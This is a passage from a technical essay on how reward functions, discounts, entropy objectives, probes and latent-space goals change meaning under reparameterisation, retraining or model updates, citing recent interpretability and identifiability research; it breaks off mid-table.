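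The potential has to be zero in any state that ends the task, which explains the example of the robot and its charger. In a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward is potential shaping with $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. If the task ends when the robot reaches the charger, the potential must be zero there, so the shaping no longer equals $c$ at every step and adding the constant can change which policies are optimal.

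The second kind of change is redistribution over successor states. It may raise the reward for one result of an action and lower the reward for another, provided that the expected reward of each action in each state stays the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[R_1(s,a,s')] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}[R_2(s,a,s')]$$

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. When the environment and discount are fixed, these are the admissible transformations of a reward, much as positive affine changes are for a utility function.

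The table gives Skalse and colleagues' main results on what different sources leave undetermined about the reward. It omits rewards for impossible transitions, which none of these sources can determine.

| Data, in unlimited amounts | Changes of reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | none |
| Exact returns of complete courses of action | shaping with zero potential at every start |
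| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of action | shaping with equal potential at every start |
| Choices between gambles over complete courses of action | the same shaping, and positive scaling |
| The policy of an agent that is noisily rational | any shaping, and redistribution |
| Every optimal action in every state | anything that keeps the same actions optimal |

It is odd that noisy comparisons reveal so much. The standard model assumes that a person who compares two stretches of behaviour with returns $G_1$ and $G_2$ picks the second with probability

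$$\frac{e^{\beta G_2}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. If $\beta = 1$ and the person picks the second 73% of the time, its return is higher by 1. The rate of mistakes thus reveals the size of the difference. A comparison with an empty stretch, in which nothing happens, also fixes the zero. A person who never made mistakes would reveal only an order, and Skalse and colleagues show that this can be too little to find the best policy when actions have uncertain results.

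This offers little reassurance, because the extra information comes from the assumed form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends very heavily on that assumption. If people's mistakes follow another pattern, the same percentages imply different rewards. If $\beta$ is unknown, the unit of reward is also unknown, because only the product $\beta G$ affects the choices.

The noisily rational agent in the table follows a similar rule. It takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the expected return of taking the action and acting optimally afterwards. Multiplying the reward by a positive number can change this agent's behaviour. If one of two actions is better by 1 and $\beta = 1$, the agent takes it 73% of the time. If the rewards are multiplied by 10, it does so more than 99.99% of the time, unless $\beta$ is also divided by 10.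 Skalse and Abate prove that if a rule gives every action some probability, varies continuously with the reward, and is unaffected by multiplying the reward by a positive number, then it gives the same policy for every reward function. Shrinking a reward function towards zero never changes the policy under such a rule, so by continuity the policy must be the one for a reward of zero everywhere. The result does not apply to an exact maximiser because its choices are not continuous, since a tiny change in reward can switch it from one action to another.

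Optimal behaviour reveals the least about the reward function. Suppose three actions in a single state have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 under one function and 3, 1 and 2 under another. An optimal agent takes the first action under both. If somebody disables that action, the best remaining action differs between the two functions.

### Equivalence that depends on the world model

For example, the robot might push a door that either latches or swings back, where what happens afterwards is worth the same in both cases. One reward function gives 1 for either result, and another gives 2 if the door latches and 0 if it swings back. As long as the two results are equally likely under the robot's model, the expected reward for a push is 1 under both functions. The functions then differ by redistribution and give the same ranking of all policies.

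Then the robot learns that the door latches nine times out of ten. A push is still worth 1 under the first function, but it is worth $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.8$ under the second. If a different action is worth 1.5 for certain, the robot should prefer that action under the first function and a push under the second.

Converting between pounds and kilograms is harmless whatever anything weighs, but redistribution is harmless only relative to a set of probabilities, which an agent keeps revising. So two agents can agree on every choice they currently face, receive the same new evidence, and disagree from then on.

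Skalse and colleagues prove that the disagreement can be arbitrarily large. Wherever the old and new probabilities differ, rewards can be redistributed among outcomes so that expected rewards stay the same under the old probabilities but take any chosen values under the new ones. Suppose the probability of latching rises only from 0.5 to 0.51. If a function gives a reward of 4951 for latching and −4949 for swinging back, the expected reward for a push is 1 before the change and 100 after it. Skalse and Abate measure the disagreement with a distance that is 0 for reward functions with the same ranking of policies and at most 1. If redistribution does not affect the data from a source, then the reward functions that fit any such data include pairs whose distance under the new probabilities is at its maximum or arbitrarily close to it, even if the probabilities changed in only one state.

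These worst cases require enormous rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 2, the push that was worth 1 can be worth at most 1.02 after the same small change. A learning algorithm that favours small rewards would therefore avoid most of the problems caused by small errors in the model, but not those caused by large errors such as the change to 0.9.

An agent that stores its reward as a function of results avoids this ambiguity. It stores a reward of 2 for latching and recalculates the expected reward when the probabilities change. The ambiguity arises when someone infers the reward from behaviour, or when the agent's designer stores only an average over results. Designers often replace $R(s,a,s')$ with the expected reward $R(s,a)$, since this changes no policy's value, but Skalse and Abate point out that the two are equivalent only for one set of transition probabilities. A robot that has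 stored a reward of 1 for pushing will keep that value after the latch improves. If a robot's model is going to change, its reward should therefore be attached to the intended results rather than to the actions that used to produce them.

The uniqueness proof for expected utility lets the agent choose between arbitrary gambles, including ones its environment would never offer. A choice between a door that is certain to latch and one that is certain to swing back would distinguish the two reward functions for the door. Choosing between policies in one environment covers only some of the possible gambles, so it leaves more of the goal undetermined.

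Potential shaping, by contrast, is harmless whatever the transition probabilities are, because the cancellation happens along each course of action separately, but it does depend on the discount. Suppose the shaping reward for the hall's potential of 10 is calculated with $\gamma = 0.9$, but the robot plans with 0.5. Entering the hall still adds 9, but leaving one step later subtracts only $0.5 \times 10 = 5$, so the robot gains 4 by going in and out. With a discount of 0.99, it loses 0.9 on the same trip. Skalse and Abate prove that if shaping can't be detected from a data source, that source can't guarantee the right optimal policies for any other discount, unless the agent's actions make no difference to what happens.

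### Discounts and time steps

An agent's discount describes its patience rather than the world, but the number still has to change if a new model divides time differently. A discount of 0.9 means 0.9 per step, so keeping that number when the steps change length would change the agent's patience.

Suppose the robot's model changes from one-hour steps to half-hour steps. To keep the hourly discount at 0.9, the discount per step must become $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.949. In general, if the new step is $k$ times as long as the old one, then $\gamma' = \gamma^k$. If the robot keeps 0.9 per step, it discounts by 0.81 per hour and becomes more impatient. Offered 1 now or 1.2 in an hour, it used to wait, because $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$. Now the later reward is worth only $0.81 \times 1.2 = 0.97$, so the robot takes the 1. The original discount can be stated without mentioning steps: a reward loses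 half its value for every 6.6 hours of delay.

If some rewards arrive at every step, the designer must rescale them as well as correct the discount. Suppose the robot earns 1 at the start of each hour for as long as the door stays closed. Keeping it closed forever is worth $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$, so the robot would leave it open permanently for a single reward of 12. With half-hour steps, the correct discount and an unchanged reward of 1 per step, keeping the door closed is worth about 19.5, so the robot would refuse the single reward. To bring that value back to 10, the reward per step must fall to about 0.513, which is slightly more than half because the second reward in each hour comes half an hour later. The single reward should stay at 12. The designer therefore has to know which rewards are rates and which are lump sums, and can't tell from the numbers alone.

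The conversion also depends on the form of the discount. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research which suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so that a reward after a delay $t$ has a weight of something like $1/(1 + kt)$. If we count $t$ in half-hours instead of hours, we have to halve $k$, whereas we had to take the square root of the discount $\gamma$. Both parameters describe impatience and can lie between 0 and 1, so a program that found one of them in an agent's memory could not determine from its value how to convert it.

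### Entropy and mutual information

Some objectives reward an agent for variety or for information. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a continuous variable $X$ with density $p$, the formula is

$$h(X) = -\int p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)\,dx$$

The entropy of a continuous variable $x$ depends on the unit of $x$, because it is calculated from the logarithm of a density, which is a probability per unit of $x$. If a robot is equally likely to be anywhere along a one-metre shelf, the entropy of its position is 0 bits when position is measured in metres, $\log_2 100$ or about 6.6 bits in centimetres, and about −10 bits in kilometres. The statement "The robot's position has an entropy of 3 bits" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the unit of length.

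A change of unit adds the same amount to every entropy, so it keeps the ranking of two distributions. Over a series of steps this is the constant from the route problem again, harmless if the number of steps is fixed and harmful if the agent can choose when to stop. Uneven changes are worse. For a smooth one-to-one change of coordinates $g$,

$$h(g(X)) = h(X) + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 |g'(X)|]$$

and the added term depends on where the distribution lies. Suppose that one plan leaves the robot somewhere between 1 and 2 metres from the door, with all distances equally likely, and another leaves it between 10 and 12 metres away. In metres the entropies are 0 and 1 bit, so an agent rewarded for entropy picks the second plan. If the model encodes distance as $\log_2 x$ instead, the first range has a width of 1 and the second a width of only 0.26. The entropies are now about −0.03 and −1.93 bits, and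 the agent picks the first plan.

A learned model need not encode distance in metres, or even on a uniform scale. Rewarding an agent for the entropy of its own latent states in effect rewards it for going wherever its encoding stretches distances. If training can also adjust the encoding to raise this reward, it can multiply every latent number by 1000 and gain about 10 bits per dimension without the agent moving.

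Entropy over a finite list of options has no unit and doesn't change when the options are renamed, but it does depend on how the list divides the possible actions. An agent that is indifferent between going left and right, and gets a bonus for the entropy of its choices, will go each way half the time. If the list includes "right" twice under different names, the agent will go right two times out of three.

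Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \iint p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\,dx\,dy$$

If the coordinates of $X$ stretch by some factor near a point, both $p(x,y)$ and $p(x)$ shrink by that factor there, and it cancels in the fraction, as the unit did in the ratio of Stendhal's weight to Austen's. For example, if a sensor reports which half of the shelf the robot is on, the entropy of the robot's position falls from 0 to −1 bit in metres and from 6.6 to 5.6 bits in centimetres, so the sensor supplies 1 bit in either unit. The information also stays the same when the coordinates stretch unevenly or when $X$ and $Y$ are changed separately, as long as the changes are one-to-one. An agent rewarded for information about a given variable therefore keeps its ranking of options when only the coordinates change.

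A drawback of mutual information is that it doesn't measure size or importance. One bit about which half of the house a child is in counts the same as one bit about which half of a tile a crumb is on. A designer who wants an agent to care more about the child has to express that through the choice of variable, and the goal then depends on that variable still being in the model after the next update.

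A designer can also repair an entropy objective by choosing a reference density $m$, for instance one that is uniform in metres, and replacing $\log_2 p(x)$ with $\log_2 (p(x)/m(x))$. The result is the same in all coordinates if $m$ changes along with them. But the agent then has to convert $m$ each time its model changes, which requires knowing how the new coordinates correspond to the old ones.

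## Which changes inside a trained network are only changes of coordinates?

An engineer can change many of the numbers inside a trained neural network without changing anything it outputs. For example, a unit might multiply its input by 3, replace a negative result with zero, and pass the result on with a weight of 4. An input of 2 becomes 6 inside the unit and adds 24 to the next layer. If the engineer doubles the first weight and halves the second, the same input becomes 12 inside the unit and still adds 24. For this input, a goal such as "keep this unit above 10" is unmet before the change and met after it, although the network behaves the same.

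### Which rewrites an architecture allows

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, gives the general rule for a layer whose activations $h$, an array of numbers, go straight into multiplication by a matrix $W$. Choose any invertible matrix $D$ and set

$$h' = Dh, \qquad W' = WD^{-1}$$

Then $W'h' = WD^{-1}Dh = Wh$, so the next layer receives the same input as before. The matrix $D$ can rotate the activations, stretch some coordinates more than others, or mix them. This change is a function-preserving reparameterisation. The network's outputs stay the same, just as the readings of the balance do when we switch from pounds to kilograms.

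*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies Stevens's scale types to measurements of AI systems, for example by treating the sorting of models by architecture as a nominal scale. Inside a network, we can read the admissible transformations off the architecture. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists them for common components. If only multiplication lies between two weight matrices, any invertible $D$ is admissible. The unit above uses the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, so multiplying its input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. With the tanh function, this works only for a change of sign. If all the units in a layer use the same function, we can also swap units along with their weights.

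Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a "residual stream", an array of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Most transformers also divide this array by its overall size before each layer. A rotation keeps the size the same, so it is compatible with this step, while an uneven stretch usually isn't. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) randomly rotated the stream of a model with 200 million parameters and put the compensating rotation into every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. The model's loss, about 3.02, changed by far less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

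Engineers make such changes for practical reasons. *PrismQuant* (2026) describes a compression method that rotates the residual stream and folds the rotation into the weights, so the rotation adds no computation when the model runs. A goal stored as an array of activations could therefore change meaning during routine compression, even if the model learns nothing.

### What a claim about activations has to specify

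*Coordinate Free Interpretability Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, asks that tools for interpreting networks give the same meaning to the same internal structure in any coordinate system. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, turn this kind of demand into a checklist. The hypothesis in their title is that networks encode concepts as directions in the space of activations. They argue that it is really a family of different claims, and that stating any one of them takes four things:

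- an equivalence group $G$, the set of changes that count as mere redescription
- an object, such as a vector or a subspace, together with a rule for how it changes under $G$
- a procedure $F$ that computes the object from the activations
- a predicate $P$, which is what the claim finally asserts about the object

Write $\phi$ for the network's activations, and $g\phi$ for the same activations after a change $g$ in $G$. The procedure must be equivariant:

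$$F(g\phi) = g\,F(\phi)$$

The predicate must be invariant, meaning it gives the same answer for an object $m$ and its changed version $gm$. Together, these two conditions ensure that the claim has the same truth value in all the coordinate systems.

Suppose the household robot's network has one average activation when the front door is closed and another when it is open. The procedure subtracts the open average from the closed one, and the object is the resulting displacement. The procedure is equivariant because stretching the activations stretches the displacement in the same way. "This displacement is the same as the one for the back door" is an invariant predicate, but "this displacement has length 7" is not, because its truth depends on the coordinates.

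Other procedures fail at the earlier step. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which activations vary most. If we multiply one coordinate by 100, that coordinate will usually dominate the direction found, whatever it encodes. The analysis then gives a different direction, rather than the old one expressed in the new coordinates.

Yao and colleagues compare three groups of changes, each contained in the one above it in the table. $A$ is any invertible matrix, $Q$ a rotation or reflection, $s$ a positive number and $t$ a shift.

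| Group | Changes that count as redescription | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | $h \mapsto Ah + t$ | how many independent directions the activations span, whether one subspace contains another |
| Similarity | $h \mapsto sQh + t$ | also angles between displacements, and which activations are nearest neighbours |
| Isometry | $h \mapsto Qh + t$ | also distances, and the length of a displacement |

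As with Stevens's scales, fewer statements hold under a larger group. Nearly any claim holds under a small enough group, so Yao and colleagues judge the strength of a claim by the largest group under which it holds. They also require $G$ to include every change of coordinates that the architecture allows at the place where the researcher reads the activations. Otherwise the claim could be true of one network and false of another that computes the same function.

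An analysis with several steps is usually robust only to the coordinate changes that every step allows. Finding a displacement by subtracting averages allows any invertible affine map, comparing it with another by angle allows only similarities, and setting its length allows only isometries. The final result of these three steps is therefore guaranteed only under isometries.

Cain measured how much a network's activations can change while its outputs stay the same. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, stretching the activations unevenly and adjusting the classifier to compensate left every prediction unchanged. The cosine similarity between pairs of activations, which depends only on the angle between them, shifted by 0.13 on average. Cain also listed each activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after the stretch, and divided the number of neighbours on both lists by the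 number on at least one. The average was 0.72, which means that a little over eight of the ten neighbours stayed, so about 16% changed, rather than the roughly 28% Cain reports. In an image classifier, a stronger stretch (20 times as much in one direction as in another) changed the nearest neighbour in about 37% of cases.

One remedy is to agree on standard coordinates. Cain suggests whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. Two versions of a network that differ by any invertible $D$ then agree up to a rotation, so angles are comparable again. However, the rescaling depends on which inputs are used to calculate it, and a different set would give different angles. A goal that uses whitened coordinates therefore has to specify the set of inputs.

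### Probes and steering vectors

Researchers use arrays of the same length as an activation for two different purposes. They use a linear probe to read a property from an activation by multiplying the matching coordinates of the two arrays and summing the products, sometimes with a constant added. They add a steering vector to an activation to change what the network does next.

Suppose the activation is $(1, 2)$ and the probe is $(3, 1)$. The reading is $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 5$. If we double the first coordinate throughout the network and adjust the weights to compensate, the activation becomes $(2, 2)$. The old probe now gives $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 2 = 8$. To give 5 again, the probe must become $(1.5, 1)$.

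Suppose $(3, 1)$ is also a steering vector. Adding it to the original activation gives $(4, 3)$, which is $(8, 3)$ in the new coordinates. To get there from $(2, 2)$ we have to add $(6, 1)$. The two arrays started out identical, and the correct conversions are $(1.5, 1)$ for the probe and $(6, 1)$ for the steering vector. In general, if $h' = Ah$, then

$$v' = Av \quad \text{(steering vector)}, \qquad w' = (A^{-1})^{\top} w \quad \text{(probe)}$$

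where $\top$ swaps rows and columns. The angle between the two arrays was zero and is now about 24 degrees. The amount by which the steering vector raises the probe's reading is 10 both before and after, so that is a quantity one can meaningfully report.

Steering vectors and probes transform the same way under a rotation, which is perhaps why the difference between their rules is easy to miss. Doubling every coordinate doubles the steering vector and halves the probe, leaving their directions unchanged. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into steering vectors is consistent under all invertible changes of coordinates, except the useless one that sends every probe to zero. A useful rule therefore requires a separate choice of geometry.

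Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call the common practice of adding a probe to an activation a "basic type mismatch". Their alternative applies to activations that directly determine a model's output probabilities. The model computes these probabilities from the products of the activation with a vector for each possible output, so output vectors have to convert in the same way as probes. Park and colleagues add the probe to the probability-weighted average of the output vectors, then find the activation that produces the new average. They prove that, among all activations with a given probe reading, this one changes the output probabilities least, as measured by a standard divergence between distributions. In a test on the language model Gemma-3-4B, they tried to turn "maintain" into "maintains". Adding the probe directly to the activation gave a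 lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, while their method mostly moved probability from one verb form to the other.

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, an online essay, proposes finding an AI's internal concept of what its designers want and pointing its internal search process at that concept. Suppose the concept is a probe with weights $(3, 1)$, and the agent picks the plan with the highest reading. One plan leads to the activation $(1, 2)$ and another to $(0, 6)$, which give readings of 5 and 6, so the agent picks the second. Doubling the first coordinate changes the activations to $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 6)$. With the old weights, the readings are now 8 and 6, so the agent picks the first plan. With the weights changed to $(1.5, 1)$, the readings are 5 and 6 again, and the agent picks the second plan as before.

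So the goal itself stays the same after the change, but the numbers that store it have to be converted. As with the two forms of discount, the right conversion also depends on how the numbers are used, since we might multiply by $(3, 1)$ or add it.

Refitting the goal from the original labelled examples, instead of converting it, can change which coordinates the goal relies on. Designers usually fit probes with a penalty on large weights, and Yao and colleagues point out that such a penalty is consistent only under isometries. Suppose two coordinates both equal 1 when the door is closed and 0 when it is open. With a very small penalty, the fitted probe is $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the first coordinate is multiplied by 10, the refitted probe gets about 99% of its closed-door reading from that coordinate. The two probes agree on every training example but disagree when the original coordinates differ,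 for example because the robot's camera fails and only its touch sensor still works.

### Queries and keys

The minimum group can differ between parts of one network. In a transformer, an attention head determines how much one token (a word or piece of a word) draws on another. It computes a query $q$ from the first token and a key $k$ from the second, and uses the product $q^{\top}k$ as a score. If we multiply the queries by any invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and the keys by $(\Lambda^{-1})^{\top}$, the two changes cancel, so the scores and the residual stream stay the same.

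Angles between keys therefore have no fixed meaning. The keys $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles, with a cosine of 0. If we triple the first coordinate of every key and divide the first coordinate of every query by 3, these keys become $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, with a cosine of 0.8, but the head computes exactly what it did before.

Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity to other keys. They don't dispute that it works well in practice. But two networks that compute the same function could discard different tokens under it. They suggest a replacement that measures how much an attention score would change, on average over the queries, if one key took the place of another:

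$$d(k_1, k_2)^2 = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\left(q^{\top}(k_1 - k_2)\right)^2\right]$$

This is the same in all coordinates because it uses only products of queries with keys.

Many current models also rotate pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on a token's position. This leaves much less freedom to change coordinates, since a change can now only rotate each pair and scale it as a whole. The scale can differ between pairs, so cosines between keys still depend on the choice of coordinates.

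### A measurement that depends on the coordinates

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) tests how much this matters for a decision based on activations. The pipeline it tests judges whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The pipeline records a model's activations on the text and on a fixed answer, finds the main directions in which the text's activations vary, and scores the answer by how much its activations lie along those directions. If the score reaches a threshold, the pipeline classifies the text as containing the evidence.

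The pipeline uses parallel analysis to choose the number of directions. This method shuffles each coordinate separately across the tokens, which destroys any relation between coordinates, and measures how much the shuffled data vary along their own main directions. It keeps the real data's main directions, starting with the one of largest variance, for as long as their variance exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled values.

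Suppose the activations of 200 tokens have two coordinates and lie along a diagonal line. Shuffling turns the line into a cloud with only a little over half as much variation in its main direction. The real variation clearly exceeds the shuffled variation, so the count is 1. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees so that the line runs along the first axis, shuffling only reorders the points on the line. The variation stays the same, so the count is 0 even though the data have the same shape as before.

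Karasan used five language models with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters and three sets of questions, about financial filings, scientific papers and general knowledge. For each model and question set, Karasan set the threshold on 20 questions and tested it on 50 others. Each question came with one text that contained the evidence and one that did not. Five rotations of each model, tested on all three question sets, gave 75 comparisons. Karasan kept the thresholds from the original coordinates and checked that the rotated models produced the same output tokens and nearly identical probabilities on test prompts.

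In the median comparison, the rotation changed the number of directions for 79% of the texts and the final classification for 26%. Across comparisons, the share of classifications that changed ranged from 0% to 44%. Refitting the thresholds might remove some of these changes but could not remove all of them, because the two texts for a question also swapped order 10% of the time in the median comparison, and applying the same threshold to both cannot change their order.

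Some of this could have been noise from the random shuffling, so Karasan repeated the analysis on unrotated activations with new shuffles, using the four models that allow every rotation. None of the 1,200 classifications changed, and only 74 of the counts did.

The pipeline standardises each coordinate before the analysis, which could also have changed the counts because standardising is sensitive to rotation. In a further control, Karasan dropped this step and only subtracted the averages. The variation of the real data along its main directions was then the same before and after rotation, apart from rounding error, yet 1,141 of 1,200 counts changed, so the shuffled comparison data must have caused the changes. Karasan also proves that a better shuffle would not solve the problem. A procedure that works only from the activations, preserves the distribution of every coordinate exactly, and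 is equivariant under all rotations cannot remove the relations between coordinates.

Two alternative scores use only products between activations, which rotations preserve, and they changed by less than one part in ten million. Given a random text with the evidence and a random text without it, the original score ranks the first higher about 70% of the time, compared with 70% and 71% for the alternatives. Removing the dependence on coordinates therefore didn't measurably worsen the ranking here, though none of these scores is very good, and the average probability that the model gives to the answer's tokens does nearly as well at 69%. Karasan used small models and one particular family of rotations, so the 26% may not carry over to other systems.

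### The particular network one has

One can object that training produces a single network, with definite numbers in it. Why should anybody care about other networks that nobody trained?

Some evidence supports this objection. Elhage and colleagues found that the axes of the residual stream are special, even though nothing in the architecture distinguishes them. A typical layer of their model had unusually large values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates, and a random rotation makes this pattern disappear. They suspect the cause is the Adam optimiser, a training method that adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. When they trained models with rotations built in, so that the residual stream no longer shared its axes with the layers, the pattern vanished from the stream and the models performed just as well. The special axes therefore seem to be a by-product of training and not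 necessary for good performance.

Coordinates also affect what a network learns next. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, $ab$, and its loss is $(ab)^2/2$. With weights $(1, 1)$ and a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent gives $(0.9, 0.9)$ and an output of 0.81. Doubling the first weight and halving the second leaves the initial output unchanged, but the same step then gives $(1.95, 0.3)$ and an output of about 0.59. The outputs differ after the step because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. *Same Function, Different Gradients* proves that if each component of a network can be rescaled in this way, rescaling can produce any ranking of the components by gradient size.

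Such a ranking is weak evidence about what a network has learned. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) recommends checking whether these measurements change under rescaling before using them as evidence.

*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) shows that rescaling a network's weights can greatly affect its later learning. Kim trained a language model with 124 million parameters and copied it. In one copy, Kim rescaled pairs of matrices, such as those for queries and keys, by factors that grew by about 22% with each layer. The two copies had almost the same loss when training resumed. After 5,000 more steps, the rescaled copy had a perplexity of 24.6 and the other 20.8 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). When Kim rebalanced each pair to equal size at the restart and every 50 steps afterwards, the gap almost disappeared. Kim also proves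 that no standard optimiser keeps two such copies equivalent if they share a learning rate. Such a rescaling is therefore a pure change of coordinates only if the network has finished learning.

Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a particular network is a fact about that network, but they reply that it is a fact about the weights and the training run that produced them, not about the function the network computes. A more general claim requires showing that the geometry also appears in other training runs.

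A goal specified as an array tied to one exact set of weights is definite, in the way that "150 pounds" is. It stays usable as long as someone records each change of coordinates and converts the array to match. An engineer who rotates a network to compress it knows the rotation and can do this. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that separately trained transformers also differ by roughly a random rotation, but nobody chose that rotation, so someone has to estimate it from the networks.

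## What still means the same after a network is retrained or replaced?

When a developer fine-tunes a network or trains a new one, there is no record of how the new activations correspond to the old ones. A goal stored as a probe or a latent point can keep its meaning only through something both networks share. Theory gives some guarantees for networks that fit the same data equally well, and experiments since 2025 show how much trained networks share in practice.

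### What identical outputs guarantee

The most favourable case is a pair of networks that give exactly the same output scores for every input. At its last layer, each network computes its scores by multiplying an array of activations $h$ by a matrix $W$, so $W_2h_2 = W_1h_1$. If the two arrays have the same length and the columns of each matrix are linearly independent, we can solve for the second network's activations:

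$$h_2 = (W_2^\top W_2)^{-1}W_2^\top W_1\,h_1$$

The second network's activations are therefore a fixed matrix times the first network's. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that this matrix is invertible if the activations span every dimension. If the networks also add constants to their scores, the activations may differ by a shift too. Invertible matrices combined with shifts form the affine group, the largest of the three groups that Yao and colleagues compare. Every linear probe on one network then has an exact counterpart on the other, but angles and distances may not match.

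The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, and separately trained networks never agree exactly, but Lee and Kondor show that nearly equal outputs force the last layers into nearly linear alignment. They also have a result for networks of different sizes. Suppose one network has 2,560 numbers per activation and another has 4,096, and each has a probe for the door and a probe for the battery that give the same readings on every input. If we ignore the directions that neither probe reads, the same two-dimensional space remains in both networks, and a goal that uses only those two readings needs only that space.

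### Which features of a latent space the data determine

In statistics, a feature of a model is identifiable if it is the same in every version of the model that gives the data the same probabilities. Latent coordinates are usually not identifiable. Suppose a robot learns to represent its position along a 10-metre corridor with a single latent number. One training run might produce $z = x$, where $x$ is the distance in metres from the charger at one end. Another might produce $z' = x^2/10$, with a decoder (which turns latent values into predicted observations) that undoes the squaring. If the second model also adjusts how likely each latent value is, both models predict the same observations with the same probabilities, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.

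The remaining freedom depends on the type of model. In probabilistic principal component analysis, where the decoder is linear, the latent space can only be rotated. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) explains that in deep models generally, the latent space can undergo any smooth one-to-one change with a smooth inverse.

They take from Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023) a way to tell which calculations this freedom affects. A task has two parts. A selection rule $s$ picks latent points, given a model $\theta$ and some data $x$, and a function $t$ computes a result from those points. Let $A$ be any change of latent coordinates that leaves the probabilities of the data the same, and write $A\theta$ for the changed model. The task is identifiable if, for every such $A$,

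$$s(A\theta, x) = A(s(\theta, x)), \qquad t(A\theta, x, A(z)) = t(\theta, x, z)$$

The selection must be equivariant, like the procedure in Yao and colleagues' checklist, and the result must be invariant, like the predicate. This requirement has the same form as the meaningfulness criterion, with the changes $A$ as the admissible transformations.

Both conditions matter. "The place in this photograph has a latent value above 4" fails because of its result, since the photograph identifies the right point in both models but that point's latent value differs between them. "The place with latent value 4 is near the charger" fails because of its selection. A latent value of 4 means 4 metres away in the first model and about 6.3 metres away in the second.

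### Distances along the data surface

Straight-line distances between latent points are not identifiable either. In the first model, the points for 1 and 2 metres from the charger are 1 apart, and so are the points for 8 and 9 metres. In the second model, those distances are 0.3 and 1.7.

Syrota and colleagues measure distance differently. They take a path $\gamma$ between two latent points, decode every point along it, and measure the length of the resulting path through the space of observations. The distance is the length of the shortest such path, called a geodesic:

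$$d(z_1, z_2) = \min_{\gamma}\ \text{length}\big(f(\gamma)\big)$$

where $f$ is the decoder. If we change the latent coordinates by $A$, the path becomes $A(\gamma)$ and the decoder becomes $f \circ A^{-1}$, which first undoes $A$ and then decodes. The two changes cancel, so the decoded path and its length stay the same. Angles, areas and volumes on the decoded surface are identifiable for the same reason.

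The proof assumes that the latent space is compact, which in practice means restricting it to a bounded range. It also assumes that each decoder is smooth, sends different latent points to different observations, and changes its output when the latent point moves slightly in any direction. Finally, it assumes that all the decoders cover exactly the same surface of possible observations. This last assumption is reasonable for a model retrained on the same data, but it fails as soon as a model learns that the world contains something new.

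The user also has to choose how to measure distances between observations. If the robot observes its position on a map in metres, geodesic distances are in metres. If it compares camera images pixel by pixel, moving a metre past patterned wallpaper counts as a longer distance than moving a metre past a white wall. Syrota and colleagues argue that most data come with units, and that an explicit choice makes the analysis more transparent, but the result still depends on that choice. They also note that a distance defined as 0 between identical points and 1 between any two different points is identifiable but not very useful.

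Choosing a better latent space generally does not make straight-line distances identifiable. Syrota and colleagues prove that these distances are identifiable only if the decoded surface has no intrinsic curvature, like a sheet of paper, flat or rolled up.

To test the theory, they trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For every pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across models by its mean. Geodesic distances varied less than straight-line ones, both for handwritten digits in a two-dimensional latent space ($t = -8.64$) and for celebrity faces in a 64-dimensional one ($t = -22.33$). The reported p-values of 1.00 are consistent with this result, because the stated null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less. Testing the opposite hypothesis would have given p-values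 near zero.

The geodesic distances still varied, although the theorem predicts no variation. Models with different random starts presumably learn slightly different surfaces, and the face model's decoder might also map two latent points to the same image. In this experiment, the models learned nothing new about the world between runs.

Neuroscientists find a similar pattern in brains. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) discusses representational drift, in which neurons keep changing their responses although the animal's behaviour stays the same. In one model of drift, single neurons come to respond to quite different places, but the similarity between the population's responses to any two places stays nearly constant.

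### Staying near a latent point

Suppose the robot's goal is "stay within distance 1 of this latent point", and the point is $z = 1$, one metre from the charger. In the first model, the robot may go up to 2 metres from the charger. What happens when the second model replaces the first depends on how much of the goal the designer converts:

| What the designer does | How far from the charger the robot may go |
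|---|---|
| Copies the number 1 and uses straight-line distance | about 4.5 metres |
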